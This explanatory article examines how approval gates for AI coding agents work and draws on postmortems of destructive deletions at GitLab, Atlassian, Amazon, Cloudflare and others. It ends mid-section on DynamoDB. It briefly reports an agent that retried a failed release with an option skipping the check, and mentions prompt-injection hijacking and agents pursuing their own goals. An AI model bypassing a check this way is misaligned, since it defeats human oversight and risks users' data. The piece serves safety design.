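# What incident records of destructive automation teach about which AI agent actions to block

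## Incident reports, agent actions and approval gates

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, change files and send requests to other systems. Many agents work on software, often with access to the same servers and databases as the engineers who use them. Since 2025, some have deleted data that their users wanted to keep. People and scripts had been doing the same for decades, and the organisations concerned often published accounts, which engineers call postmortems. The VOID (2024), a public database of postmortems, has drawn on more than 10,000 of them.

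A destructive action removes or overwrites data, or stops a service, in a way that is hard or impossible to undo. One example is dropping the only copy of a customer table. Clearing out temporary files doesn't count. Ordinary software work involves constant deleting and overwriting, so an agent that could do neither would be of little use. The problem is to pick out the few actions that should be blocked or need a person's approval, and to make as many of the others as possible reversible.

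### How an agent runs a command

AI agents usually combine a language model, which only produces text, with a program called the harness, which carries out the actions specified in that text and enforces the agent's permissions. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works this way. Its harness also manages the text that the model receives, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

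Suppose a user tells an agent that the build is broken and asks it to clean it up and run it again. The harness sends this message to the model, along with the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to use one tool in a particular way. Here, the call is to run `rm -rf build` in the shell, the program that executes typed commands. On Linux or a Mac, that command deletes the `build` directory and everything beneath it, without prompting for confirmation or moving anything to a recycle bin.

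At this point the files are unchanged. The harness holds the request and can compare it with a list of rules, show it to the user, pass it to another program to decide, or let it through. If the call goes ahead, the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model. A successful `rm` prints nothing, so the output doesn't show the model what the directory contained. The model then proposes its next call, probably the command that rebuilds the program, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. A larger job, such as reorganising a program's login code and updating the tests, can take dozens of calls, according to Anthropic.

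The agent can run any command that the user who started it could type. If a call is refused, the model receives the rejection as the call's result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when space runs short in a long session, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear when this happens. An instruction to leave a certain database alone could be lost this way.

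### The information available to a gate

An approval gate is any check that a person or program makes on a proposed tool call before it runs. Claude Code's manual mode prompts the user before each file edit or shell command. In its auto mode, now the starting mode for interactive sessions, a second language model reviews most actions instead.

Any approval gate can only catch dangers that show up in the information it has. That information comes in four kinds, and the same deletion looks different in each.

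| Information | What it reveals about `rm -rf build` | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the command | The command deletes a whole directory without confirmation | Which machine it will run on, what the directory holds, whether anyone wants it gone |
| The user's request and the agent's earlier actions | The user asked for a clean rebuild, or asked only why the build was slow | A colleague keeps the only copy of a dataset in that directory |
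| The present state of the system | The current location, the directory's contents, whether a backup exists | Whether the user would accept the loss |
| The command's observed effects | The exact files that vanish when the command runs on a copy | Whether the user would accept the loss, and any effect on systems that the copy does not include |

A text rule only matches the wording of a command against patterns. A session classifier is a language model that judges an action from the user's messages and the agent's actions so far. This lets it catch overeager actions, which an agent takes to help with the task but which go beyond what the user authorised. An effects check runs the command in isolation and judges the result before keeping it.

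Approval gates usually receive facts about the current state as a supplement to other information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example involving Git, the program that most software teams use to record versions of their code. The command `git reset --hard` can discard work that a programmer has not yet recorded. Its text is the same whether it would discard nothing or three days of work, so the harness now gives Claude Code's classifier the repository's current status before such a command runs.

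The Git example consists of two commands with the same wording, one dangerous and one harmless. A dangerous case's safe twin is a harmless case that the gate cannot distinguish from it. A rule that checks only the text, however refined, must block both commands or allow both. More information lets a gate separate more such pairs, but takes more resources to obtain. Matching text takes almost no computation, while trying out a command requires a copy of whatever it touches. This is feasible for files on one machine, and Claude Code already saves a snapshot of each file before editing it. Anthropic notes that such snapshots cannot cover actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems, where a mistake may well do the most damage.

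### Two error rates

A gate's false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. The two rates have different denominators, which is easy to forget when comparing them.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,020 commands in a month, 20 of them dangerous. A gate blocks 18 of the 20, so its false negative rate is 2/20, or 10%. It also blocks 100 of the 10,000 harmless commands, a false positive rate of 1%. Of the 118 commands it blocks, 100 are harmless, so about 85% of its alarms are false even though the false positive rate is only 1%. This happens because harmless commands are so much more common than dangerous ones. The chance of a wrongful block also grows over a long task. If each of 50 harmless commands has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, the chance that at least one is blocked is 1 − 0.99^50,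 or roughly 40%.

A gate's false negative and false positive rates mean little separately, because blocking every action brings the false negative rate to zero and allowing every action does the same for the false positive rate.

Human reviewers can also have high error rates. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that 143 testers refused it, a false negative rate of about 86%. Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The exact rate may not apply to engineers on live systems, because the testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative. The decline with repetition is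 harder to attribute to those factors, and it is consistent with ordinary use, where Anthropic finds that people approve 97% of prompts. Anthropic planted only dangerous commands, so there is no false positive rate for the testers.

### What a postmortem contains

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the causes, and the follow-up actions meant to prevent a recurrence. Henderson (2017), in *Software Engineering at Google*, describes the usual document as having a title and summary, a section that tries to quantify the damage, a timeline, the root causes, a review of what worked and what did not, and a list of action items. The timeline is the most valuable part for a study of gates because, in a good postmortem, it gives the command, the machine it ran on, and what the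 operator believed at that moment.

Google requires its postmortems to be blameless, so the writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted properly on the information they had. The company reasons that people who fear punishment stop reporting problems. The policy also helps designers of approval gates, who need to know what information the operator lacked, because writers who cannot blame the operator have to explain this.

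The lessons in a postmortem are weaker evidence than the events it records, because the command that ran and its target do not depend on who takes part in the review. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) extracted 50 stated lessons from 13 public reports by companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack, and found that 29 of them came with at least one planned action. Engineers and managers interviewed for the paper said that the lessons do depend on who takes part. One organisation even holds several postmortems on the same incident, with different people, and each discussion covers different things.

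### Why old incidents bear on agents

Most postmortems concern people and conventional scripts, but they are still relevant to AI agents because a computer applies the same permissions to a command whoever wrote it. A database that receives a deletion request with valid credentials carries it out, and the loss depends on the target, the state of the system and the backups. Replacing an engineer with a language model doesn't change these factors or the blast radius, which is the most that one action can damage.

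Agents and human operators also make some of the same underlying mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. One is an honest mistake about how much the action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a test resource or someone else's branch as its own. An engineer made this kind of mistake in the incident GitLab (2017) described, wiping a database directory on the primary server while believing it was the secondary. Another reason, overeager behaviour, has looser human parallels. Accounts of ordinary operator error are of little use for understanding the other two, which are hidden instructions in a file or web page that hijack the agent, and a model that pursues goals of its own.

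The comparison has other weaknesses. An agent can issue far more commands than a person, and faster than anyone can read them, so a mistake that a person might make once a year has many more chances to occur. When a step fails, a script stops or continues as its programmer specified, whereas an agent tries to solve the problem. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. A safeguard that reliably stopped a script may therefore just lead an agent to try another way, so a gate has to block different commands that would have the same result.

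In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician and safety researcher Richard Cook argues that most failures that could lead to accidents are stopped in time, and that the people doing the work usually stop the ones that come closest. This suggests that systems run by human operators were safer than their written safeguards alone would have made them. If an agent replaces the operator, some of that unwritten protection may be lost.

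In one respect, agents leave better evidence than people do. Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result of a session to a file, whereas investigators of a human error must often reconstruct what the operator saw and thought. The company that holds the file decides whether the public can read it.

### Limits of the records as evidence

Public incident reports contain only what firms choose to publish. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of language models built on such reports, warns that the stated causes reflect what engineers choose to document under operational and disclosure constraints. For *Failures and Fixes* (2020), Sillito and Kutomi looked through 584 reports to find 15 that suited their study. Most reports covered the cause and the repair but left out how engineers detected and investigated the problem, often, they suggest, because the aim was to reassure users. The cause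 and the repair are more useful for deciding which agent actions to block. But published reports also favour big incidents, and private accounts may do the same, since the engineers Sillito and Kutomi interviewed also tended to recount their notable incidents, some of them years old.

Near misses mostly go unrecorded. Google's list of common triggers for a postmortem includes data loss of any kind, visible downtime and emergency intervention by an engineer. A deletion command run on the wrong server meets none of these conditions if the directory is empty, although the error is the same as one that destroys data. Aviation has tried to collect reports of such events since 1976 through a confidential system that offers pilots limited immunity as an incentive. Even so, the US regulator, the FAA, cautions that the reports cover only a portion of similar events and that analysts generally should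 not use them to determine distributions or trends, though it recommends them for identifying hazards.

Hindsight distorts the accounts that do exist. Cook argues that once readers know the outcome, the warning signs seem more obvious than they were to the people involved, who were gambling under uncertainty, as they also were on all the days when things went well. A command such as `rm -rf` can look reckless in a postmortem even though people run it routinely. Cook also argues that blocking the last act in the chain does little to prevent further accidents, because the combination of hidden faults keeps changing and the same accident was unlikely to recur anyway. This is an objection to approval gates in general, and a strong one to a rule that bans one command after one disaster. It is weaker against a gate that checks a general condition, such as whether a backup exists, because many different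 chains of events can end in a deletion without a backup.

The last gap is that nobody counts the harmless runs. Suppose the published record contained five disasters from one command and one from another. If engineers ran the first command a million times a year and the second a hundred times, the second would be 2,000 times more dangerous per use, but the postmortems wouldn't show it. Records of AI incidents have the same defect, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) warns about its own catalogue. Neither kind of record can therefore show how often a given command goes wrong or how many harmless uses a rule against it would block.

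## Commands aimed at the wrong target

A good postmortem can show what was wrong with a particular command at the moment it ran. In several well-documented incidents, engineers had a sound reason to carry out a routine operation that day, but they applied it to the wrong machine, the wrong kind of object or too many servers at once.

### GitLab, January 2017

GitLab.com is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. In January 2017, a single primary server, db1, handled all of its database traffic. A secondary server, db2, existed only to take over if db1 failed. Through a process called replication, db1 recorded every change in a log, and db2 read the log and made the same changes to its own copy of the database.

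On 31 January, a surge of activity left db2 too far behind to catch up, because db1 had already discarded parts of the log that db2 still needed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) attributes some of the load to spam and some to a background job that was deleting an employee's account. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and staff scheduled the account for removal by accident because GitLab's process for handling such reports made the details easy to overlook. The load from this mistaken removal helped lead to the deletion on the wrong server.

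Repairing db2 meant emptying its data directory and copying the whole database from db1. An engineer correctly emptied the directory and started the copying program, which printed nothing useful and seemed to hang. The team changed two settings on db1 and restarted the database there, but the program still seemed to hang. It was working normally, since it waits without printing anything until the primary database, here db1, starts sending data. GitLab's instructions did not explain this, and the colleague who knew about it was not around. GitLab's shorter account (2017), published the day after the incident, adds that the wait can last ten minutes and that, before replication failed, the engineer working on the problem had meant to sign off for the night.

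At about 23:30 UTC, the engineer suspected that the data directory on db2 was interfering with the copying program and decided to remove it. The deletion ran on db1 instead. The engineer noticed after a second or two and stopped it, but about 300 GB had already been deleted and only about 4.5 GB remained.

The same deletion had been correct on db2 shortly before. Repeating it there would have been harmless, even though the diagnosis behind it was mistaken, because db2's directory was already empty or nearly so. The only thing wrong with the command was the machine it ran on, and its text would have been the same on either machine. *Database Incident* (zph, 2017) preserves a copy of the public notes GitLab's staff kept during the recovery, in which the command appears as `rm -Rvf`. This is `rm -rf` with an option that prints each file's name as it is deleted. That option may explain why the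 engineer noticed so fast, since db2 should have had almost nothing to print.

According to GitLab's *Update PS1 across all hosts*, the prompt that a server displays before each typed command showed the machine's name, but only in a short form such as `db1`, and in the same colours on live and test servers. The proposal was to make the prompt red on live servers and yellow on test servers, and to show more of the name. The colours would not have exposed this mistake, because db1 and db2 were both live servers. Their longer names would still have differed by one digit.

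The directory's size and use were clearer signs. On db1, it held about 300 GB and a database that GitLab.com was using. Checking its size before deleting it would have revealed far more data than the few leftover files expected at most. But the engineer was sure which server it was, so had no reason to check.

The damage also depended on facts that were not visible in the command or the server's name. Emptying db2 was correct, but it had removed the copy that could have taken over. The daily backups did not exist because the backup program was too old for the database version and stopped with an error each time. The receiving mail server rejected the emails reporting these failures because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed its other backups were enough, and nobody was responsible for testing them.

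GitLab lost less data than it might have because an engineer happened to have taken a snapshot by hand about six hours earlier, to get fresh data for an unrelated test. The latest automatic snapshot was almost 24 hours old. Copying the data back from slow disks took around 18 hours, and GitLab permanently lost about six hours of database changes, including an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Customers' code was stored on other servers and survived. In response, GitLab worked on recovery and clearer server names rather than on restricting commands.

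### Atlassian, April 2022

The engineer at GitLab knew the right target but was logged in to the wrong server. At Atlassian, the error was in the list of targets, which another team had sent to the people who ran the deletion.

Atlassian makes workplace software such as Jira, for tracking tasks, and Confluence, for shared documents. Each customer has a site that contains all of its Atlassian products. In 2021, Atlassian built the functions of a separate app called Insight into one of those products, so it needed to delete the old app from the sites that still had it. It already had a script for this.

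Atlassian (2022) traces the error to the handover between the two teams. The team that requested the deletion was supposed to send the identifiers of the apps, but sent the identifiers of the sites where the apps were installed. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and did not warn the caller whether a request would delete an app or a site and everything in it.

The script went through peer review, a test and a small live run before the damaging run, and each missed the error for a different reason. The reviewers concentrated on which operation the script called and how it called it, both of which were correct, but did not look up what the identifiers referred to. This is a natural way to review a program, since a program normally does the same kind of thing to any list it receives. Here, the same call could remove either a single app or a customer's entire site, depending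 on the identifiers it was given.

The test took place in staging, a separate environment where engineers try out changes before using them in production, the live environment that customers use. The identifiers on the list did not exist in staging, so the test could show that the script ran properly, but not what it would delete in production.

The small live run covered 30 sites and deleted only the Insight app, as intended. The identifiers for those sites were the correct app identifiers because engineers had collected them before the miscommunication. Trying a change on a few customers first is a good precaution when the rest of the batch resembles the sample, but this sample came from a different list. Trying one entry from the new list and then checking the customer's site would have revealed the problem with the loss of only one site.

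The second run started at 07:38 UTC on 5 April 2022 and went through the list in order. By 08:01, it had deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, or about one site every 1.6 seconds. The first customer complained at 07:46. If the script ran at an even pace, more than 500 of the sites still existed then. But Atlassian's monitoring had detected nothing, because the script had deleted the sites through a standard workflow, and the company did not confirm the link between the complaint and the script until 08:53.

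The script apparently had a second wrong setting. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* quotes a statement that Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, published before the full review came out. He wrote that the script ran with "the wrong execution mode and the wrong list of IDs". TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022) quotes the statement at greater length. One mode, for everyday work, marked data for deletion but kept it recoverable. The other deleted data permanently, for cases where legal compliance required it. Both modes were legitimate, as were both kinds of identifier. Atlassian left the mode out of its later review, which attributes the incident to the identifiers and the missing warning. If the earlier statement is right, the list determined what the script deleted and the mode determined how hard it would be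 to recover.

Atlassian's backups worked, and the company reported losing no more than five minutes of data per customer, although for 57 customers it first restored some databases to an earlier point and had to recover the remaining data later. The last customers still waited up to 14 days, because Atlassian could easily restore one site but had no tools for restoring hundreds. Each database held many customers' data, so engineers had to extract the deleted sites' records from the backups without disturbing other customers' data.

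Atlassian's first recovery method created a new site for each deleted one, with new identifiers, so engineers had to replace the old identifiers wherever other systems had stored them. Each batch took about 70 steps and 48 hours, and restoring every site this way would have taken three weeks. After four days, Atlassian proposed a method that kept the old identifiers and removed more than half of the steps. The script had also deleted the site addresses that customers needed to open a support ticket and the contact details that Atlassian needed to reach customers' administrators. Atlassian immediately blocked bulk site deletions and promised to move to soft deletes.

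GitLab restored service within a day but permanently lost some data, while Atlassian took two weeks to recover almost everything. To reverse a deletion, a team therefore needs a backup and a practised way to restore as much as one command can delete.

### Amazon S3, February 2017

Amazon S3 is a storage service run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Many websites and other Amazon services keep their files in it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), its engineers were investigating slow billing on 28 February. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, an authorised team member following established instructions ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed more servers than intended.

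The extra servers supported two other subsystems. One was the index, which records the location of every object in the region. S3 needs it to read, list, store or delete any object. The other subsystem assigned space to new objects and needed the index to work. Both had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. AWS had not fully restarted either one in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in that time, and the restart, including checks on the integrity of the records, took longer than expected.

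S3 began to serve stored files again at 12:26 p.m. and recovered fully at 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command. Other Amazon services that depended on it failed in the meantime. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the individual entries on its public status page because the software for editing them relied on S3. AWS does not mention any lost data, so the command appears to have been destructive only in that it stopped a service.

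AWS removes servers as part of ordinary maintenance and designs S3 to cope with the loss of significant capacity. Whether a removal was safe or disastrous therefore depended largely on the state of the system, specifically how many servers each subsystem would have left compared with how many it needed. AWS has not published the command or the faulty input, so outsiders cannot tell whether a careful colleague reading the command as the operator typed it would have noticed anything odd.

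AWS changed the tool so that it removes capacity more slowly and will not take any subsystem below its minimum. An operator can still name the wrong servers through a typing error, but the tool should stop before the mistake disables a subsystem. Slower removal also gives people more time to notice a mistake, whereas the engineer at GitLab noticed almost at once and was still too late.

### Targets set outside the command

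In some incidents, the wrong target came from a configuration error rather than from a command someone typed. Programmers run automated tests constantly, and many tests need a database in a known state. At GitHub, another site for storing code, the test suite destroyed and re-created its database before every run. In 2010, an engineer was upgrading the system that runs these tests when a configuration error pointed it at the production database, according to GitHub's *Today's Outage*. The suite destroyed and re-created that database instead. GitHub restored it from a backup but warned that some changes made after the backup, such as updates to proposed code changes, might be gone.

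DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers, had a similar accident on 5 April 2017. An automated testing process using production credentials deleted its primary database, according to DigitalOcean's *Update on the April 5th 2017 Outage* (2017). Engineers discovered the deletion within three minutes of the first alerts. Customers' existing servers kept running, but for nearly five hours nobody could create or manage servers.

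DigitalOcean lost no data because it had a time-delayed replica, a copy of the database that applies each change after a set interval, which leaves time to stop it before it repeats a deletion. Most of the outage was spent waiting for data to copy across the network. About two months earlier, GitLab had also lost its primary database to a mistake about the target, and it lost six hours of data. The outcomes differed because of what each company had available to restore from.

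A configuration change caused GitHub's loss. The code that deleted the database had run many times without harm, and the change did not touch it. An approval gate that checked only the command for starting the tests would find no deletion. It would also need to check whether the tests destroy a database and which database the configuration points to. DigitalOcean's account is too short to show what its test process ran, but the credentials determined which database it reached, as the configuration did at GitHub. Both companies responded with plans to limit what a misconfigured test could reach. GitHub planned to make production servers unreachable from the test machine, and DigitalOcean to reduce access to its primary system for certain actions.

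A default value can redirect a command in the same way. In March 2019, the University of Cambridge was automating backup and recovery for its own GitLab installation. By default, the script restored a backup to a test installation. According to the university's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019), an engineer accidentally changed this default from test to production while editing the script, then ran a practice recovery, which overwrote the production installation with an older copy.

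The error messages and slow responses that followed could have alerted the team, but the engineers blamed them on an unrelated surge in traffic at the same time. The live site lost about 22 hours of data. A later backup contained nearly all of it, but the team took about an hour to discover this, partly because it could not tell whether that backup dated from before or after the accident. The team reasoned that users would have started rebuilding their projects on the live site by then, and that a second restoration would erase that work. The university instead put the recovered data on a parallel site so that users could move what they needed by hand.

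The engineer's command did not name a target, so rereading it would not have helped. The danger came from a line in the script that the engineer had recently changed. The university removed the default target, so whoever runs a restoration now has to name one. They must then type the name again, and the script stops if the two do not match.

### The same action, safe and dangerous

Each of these actions had a safe twin, and in several cases the same organisation had carried out the safe twin shortly before.

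| Incident | What did the damage | Its safe twin | Where the difference could be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Deleting the database directory on db1 | The same deletion on db2 earlier that night | The server's name, and the size and use of the directory |
| Atlassian | Running the script on 883 site identifiers | Running it on app identifiers for 30 sites | Atlassian's records of what each identifier referred to |
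| Amazon S3 | Removing too many servers | Removing a few servers from one subsystem | The capacity each subsystem had and needed |
| GitHub | Running the tests against production | Every earlier run of the tests | The test system's configuration |
| DigitalOcean | Running automated tests with production credentials | Running them with test credentials | The database that the credentials opened |
| University of Cambridge | Restoring an old backup to production | Restoring it to the test installation | The default target in the script |

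Banning the operation in the second column would also have banned the one in the third. GitLab could not have repaired db2 without emptying it, and GitHub's tests relied on a fresh database. A gate needed the actual target, which in most of these cases was not in the command. It came from the server the engineer had logged in to, a configuration or a default. Atlassian's list did name its targets, but checking them required looking the names up.

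Earlier successes made the dangerous actions look safer. Atlassian had just run its script on 30 sites without trouble, and GitHub's tests had always destroyed the right database. Those runs were good evidence that the procedure worked, but not that a new target was the right one. A person or language model that approves a command because it worked last time could therefore miss that it is aimed at the wrong target.

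The amount a command would remove is a more promising warning sign, if the gate measures the right quantity. At GitLab, the engineer expected to delete almost nothing and deleted 300 GB. At Amazon, the operator meant to remove a few servers and removed many. But a limit on the number of items would have been little use at Atlassian, where the engineers meant to delete one app from each of 883 sites and deleted the entire sites instead.

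Asking for confirmation has a similar weakness. GitLab's engineer would have answered yes to a prompt about deleting the database directory, but might have answered differently if the prompt had shown that the directory was on db1, the primary, and held 300 GB. Atlassian's operators could have checked every identifier against the list they had received and found a perfect match, because the list itself was wrong. They needed to know what the identifiers referred to. The deletion interface must have had that information, since it deleted either an app or a site depending on the identifier.

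## Deletions by automation that worked out its own target

At GitLab and Atlassian, people started a deletion with the wrong target. Companies also delete a lot of data through scheduled jobs that run with nobody present, clearing out old logs, closed accounts and spare copies of databases. Each job works out what to delete from a list, a date or a setting. If that value is empty, missing or out of date, the job can delete far more than its programmer intended. The last human action may have been days or months earlier, in an edit or a form that did not mention deletion.

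### One line with two meanings

A shell script can store a value under a name, called a variable, and use the name in later commands. The shell replaces the name with the value just before it runs each command. In this session, the lines that start with `$` are typed commands and the others are output:

```
$ ls data
alice  bob  old-logs
$ dir=old-logs
$ rm -rf "data/$dir"
$ ls data
alice  bob
$ unset dir
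$ rm -rf "data/$dir"
$ ls data
ls: cannot access 'data': No such file or directory
```

The same command text produced both deletions. With `dir` set to `old-logs`, the shell ran `rm -rf "data/old-logs"` and removed some old logs. After `unset dir`, it ran `rm -rf "data/"` and removed the whole directory, including Alice's and Bob's files. By default, the shell treats an unset variable as empty text and prints no warning.

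Programmers can guard against this by writing `${dir:?}` instead of `$dir`, which stops the shell from running the command when the variable is missing or empty. The setting `set -u` is weaker because it stops the script at a missing variable but accepts an empty one. A variable can end up empty if the script gets the directory name from another program and that program prints nothing. Neither guard helps if the variable holds the wrong name.

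An approval gate can tell the two deletions apart only if it has the value at the moment of deletion. In a script, that value may not exist until earlier lines have run.

### Kyoto University, December 2021

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied Kyoto University's supercomputer and the script that backed up its storage. The script used `find`, a program that searches for files by properties such as age, to delete logs more than 10 days old. HPE revised the script and renamed the variable passed to `find` to make the script more readable. It then installed the new version over the old one while the old one was still running, according to HPE's letter of apology, which The Stack quotes in translation.

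Bash, the shell that ran the script, reads a script piece by piece as it runs, so it continued with lines from the new version. Those lines used the new variable name, but the lines that had already run had presumably set the old one. Because the variable was undefined, `find` deleted old files in `/LARGE0` instead of old logs. The university's notices show that `/LARGE0` held the researchers' original files, although The Stack describes it as backup storage.

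The deletion ran for 43 hours, from 17:32 on 14 December to 12:43 on 16 December. Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) reports a loss of about 34 million files, or 77 TB, belonging to 14 research groups. The job deleted only files that nobody had updated since 17:32 on 3 December, exactly 11 days before it began. This is consistent with `find`, which normally counts age in whole days, so "more than 10" means at least 11. The age limit apparently worked as designed, and only the location was wrong. The age limit may also explain why the job ran for almost two days, since researchers are slower to notice the loss of files they have not used recently.

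Four of the groups could not restore their files from backup. The university had backed up `/LARGE0` by regularly synchronising it with a second storage area. Backups that ran after the deletion removed the second copy too, judging by the university's statement as translated in Gizchina's *Japan's Kyoto University Lost 77TB Important Data* (2021).

Both versions of the script were apparently safe if run from start to finish. A reviewer comparing them would have seen a harmless name change, and a full test of the new version would probably have passed. The danger came from overwriting the file while the script was in use, which neither check would have shown. A common precaution is to save the new version as a separate file and then rename it to replace the old one, so that the running shell keeps reading the old text.

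### Cloudflare, February 2026

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks. Some customers bring their own internet addresses, in blocks called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it will receive traffic for them. If it withdraws the announcement, the customer's services become unreachable. Cloudflare's staff used to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked. The company considered this risky, so it wrote a task to regularly look up the prefixes awaiting removal and remove them.

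*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) includes the faulty request and the server code that received it. An automated task requested `/v1/prefixes?pending_delete`, which was meant to return only the prefixes that customers had asked to remove. The server would have returned that shorter list if `pending_delete` had any value, even `false`. Because the task sent the name with no value, the server returned every customer prefix, and the task treated them all as awaiting deletion.

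Engineers merged this code into the shared version of the program on 5 February. The release containing it finished on 20 February at 17:46 UTC, and the task began removing prefixes ten minutes later. At 18:46, an engineer identified the task and stopped it. Because the task worked through the list gradually, it had by then withdrawn only about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes that customers had brought.

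Many customers could restore their announcements themselves through Cloudflare's website. But about 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to restore those settings. One affected company, Laravel (2026), found the option to restore its prefixes unavailable and was down for about 3 hours and 15 minutes. Cloudflare finished the repairs at 23:03. It reports a total duration of 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline shows an hour less between the first withdrawal and the last repair.

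The request that caused the damage only read data. A gate that allows all reads and checks deletions would have let it through. The deletions that followed would then have looked like those customers regularly ask for, although no customer had asked for these. Staff doing the work by hand would have started from a customer's request, so the old procedure included a check that the new task lacked.

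Cloudflare's engineers tested the change by following the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix, and those worked. They did not test the task acting without a customer's instruction, and the mock data in the staging environment was not good enough to expose the fault. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) describes the change as part of an effort to make the system more reliable.

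### Zalando, November 2022

A single extra letter had a similar effect at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Zalando divides its systems among many AWS accounts and keeps a configuration file that describes them. A background job reads the file and works out what to create, change or remove in each account. An engineer proposed an edit for a test account that also accidentally changed the field name `metadata` to `metadpata` (Ocytko and Roccia, 2024, *Tale of 'metadpata'*).

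The job used the `metadata` field to find the accounts it should work on. Without the field, it found no accounts and treated the empty result as an instruction to close all of them. It began deleting DNS records, which map names, such as a website's, to numerical addresses. The shop went offline. Most of the engineers also lost access to their AWS accounts and internal tools, which depended on the same records, and some hurried to save the addresses still stored on their own computers. The deletion hit an error partway through, which limited the damage, and service returned within a few hours.

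A job that deletes everything missing from a list of things to keep will delete everything if the list is empty, whereas an empty list of things to delete does no harm. Many tools for managing cloud systems work from a description of what should exist, so an agent can request a deletion just by removing or misspelling a line in a file, which a gate would register as a file edit. Ocytko and Roccia say that reviewers often misjudge such tools because they expect the tools to change only what was intended. In this incident, the intended change concerned one test account.

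Zalando had also sped up its deletion of apparently unused accounts to save money, which left less time to discover that someone still used them.

### UniSuper, May 2024

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, ran many of its systems on a private cloud, a set of virtual machines that Google Cloud operated for it. In May 2024, Google's automation deleted one of the fund's private clouds. In a joint statement, UniSuper and Google Cloud attributed the deletion to a misconfiguration made when Google set up the private cloud (UniSuper, 2024).

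Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains how automation deleted a customer's private cloud. In early 2023, Google's operators created the private cloud with an internal tool because the customer needed capacity in a particular place. They left one field blank, and the tool set it to a one-year term, a default that nobody knew about. When the term ended, the system would automatically delete the private cloud. Google says the operators followed its internal control protocols, so the protocols evidently allowed the field to be left blank.

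A year later, the system carried out the deletion, as the setting specified. UniSuper received no warning, because Google notified customers before a deletion only if they had requested the deletion themselves. The warnings therefore went only to customers who already knew. Sending a notice before every deletion, whatever had started it, would have warned UniSuper too.

The deletion affected a single private cloud that spanned two of Google's zones, which are separate sites within a region, so having machines in both zones did not help. UniSuper's backups in Google Cloud Storage, a different Google service, survived in the same region, and the recovery used them together with third-party backup software. Recovery still took several days of round-the-clock work. UniSuper's chief executive expected to begin restoring services to members on 9 May, at first with account balances from 29 April,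 according to iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024).

Someone checking the form in 2023 would have seen an empty field, which is normal when some fields are optional. The danger would have been obvious if the tool had shown the settings it was about to apply, including the date it would delete everything.

### Azure DevOps, May 2023

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. Its engineers sometimes take snapshots (copies) of databases to investigate problems or test improvements, and a daily job deletes old snapshots. In 2023, Microsoft replaced an outdated library that the service's code used to control Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. This meant replacing calls to the library throughout the code, all in one large pull request (a set of proposed changes for colleagues to review).

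According to the Microsoft postmortem that Data Center Dynamics quotes at length, a mistaken swap made the new version of a clean-up job delete the server that hosted a snapshot database, instead of just the database. Microsoft first released the new version internally, and nothing happened. When it reached customers' systems in Brazil, the job found a snapshot old enough to delete. On 24 May, it removed the server and all 17 production databases on it.

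The job correctly identified an old snapshot, but a fault in its code made it delete a server that held 17 databases in use. The Atlassian deletion also removed the wrong kind of object, but there the fault was in the list. Checking the snapshot's age or name would not have caught the error, and neither would a limit on the number of deletions, because the job issued only one. A gate would have had to check what kind of object the call deleted and whether the server held databases in use.

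The internal release was weak evidence of safety because the faulty line apparently never ran during it. A clean-up job deletes nothing until something is old enough, so days without trouble may just mean that it has not deleted anything yet. The fault was also hard for reviewers to see because the pull request was large and the dangerous substitution looked like the many others in it.

Microsoft knew of the problem within 20 minutes and lost no data, but the outage lasted more than ten hours. The team needed help from an Azure engineer. Some databases also predated a newer type of backup, so Microsoft had to copy them to another region, which added hours. The web servers then kept restarting a preparation step that took around 90 minutes. Whenever one or two were ready, the full load of customer traffic overwhelmed them. Microsoft eventually blocked all traffic until every server was ready.

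### Amazon DynamoDB, October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS sells to customers and uses to run many of its own services. Programs find it through a DNS name, which leads to a large and changing group of machines that share the traffic. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two components that keep these DNS records current. A Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines to use. Three Enactors each look for new plans and apply them to one DNS name after another. The Enactors run independently so that one can fail without harm.

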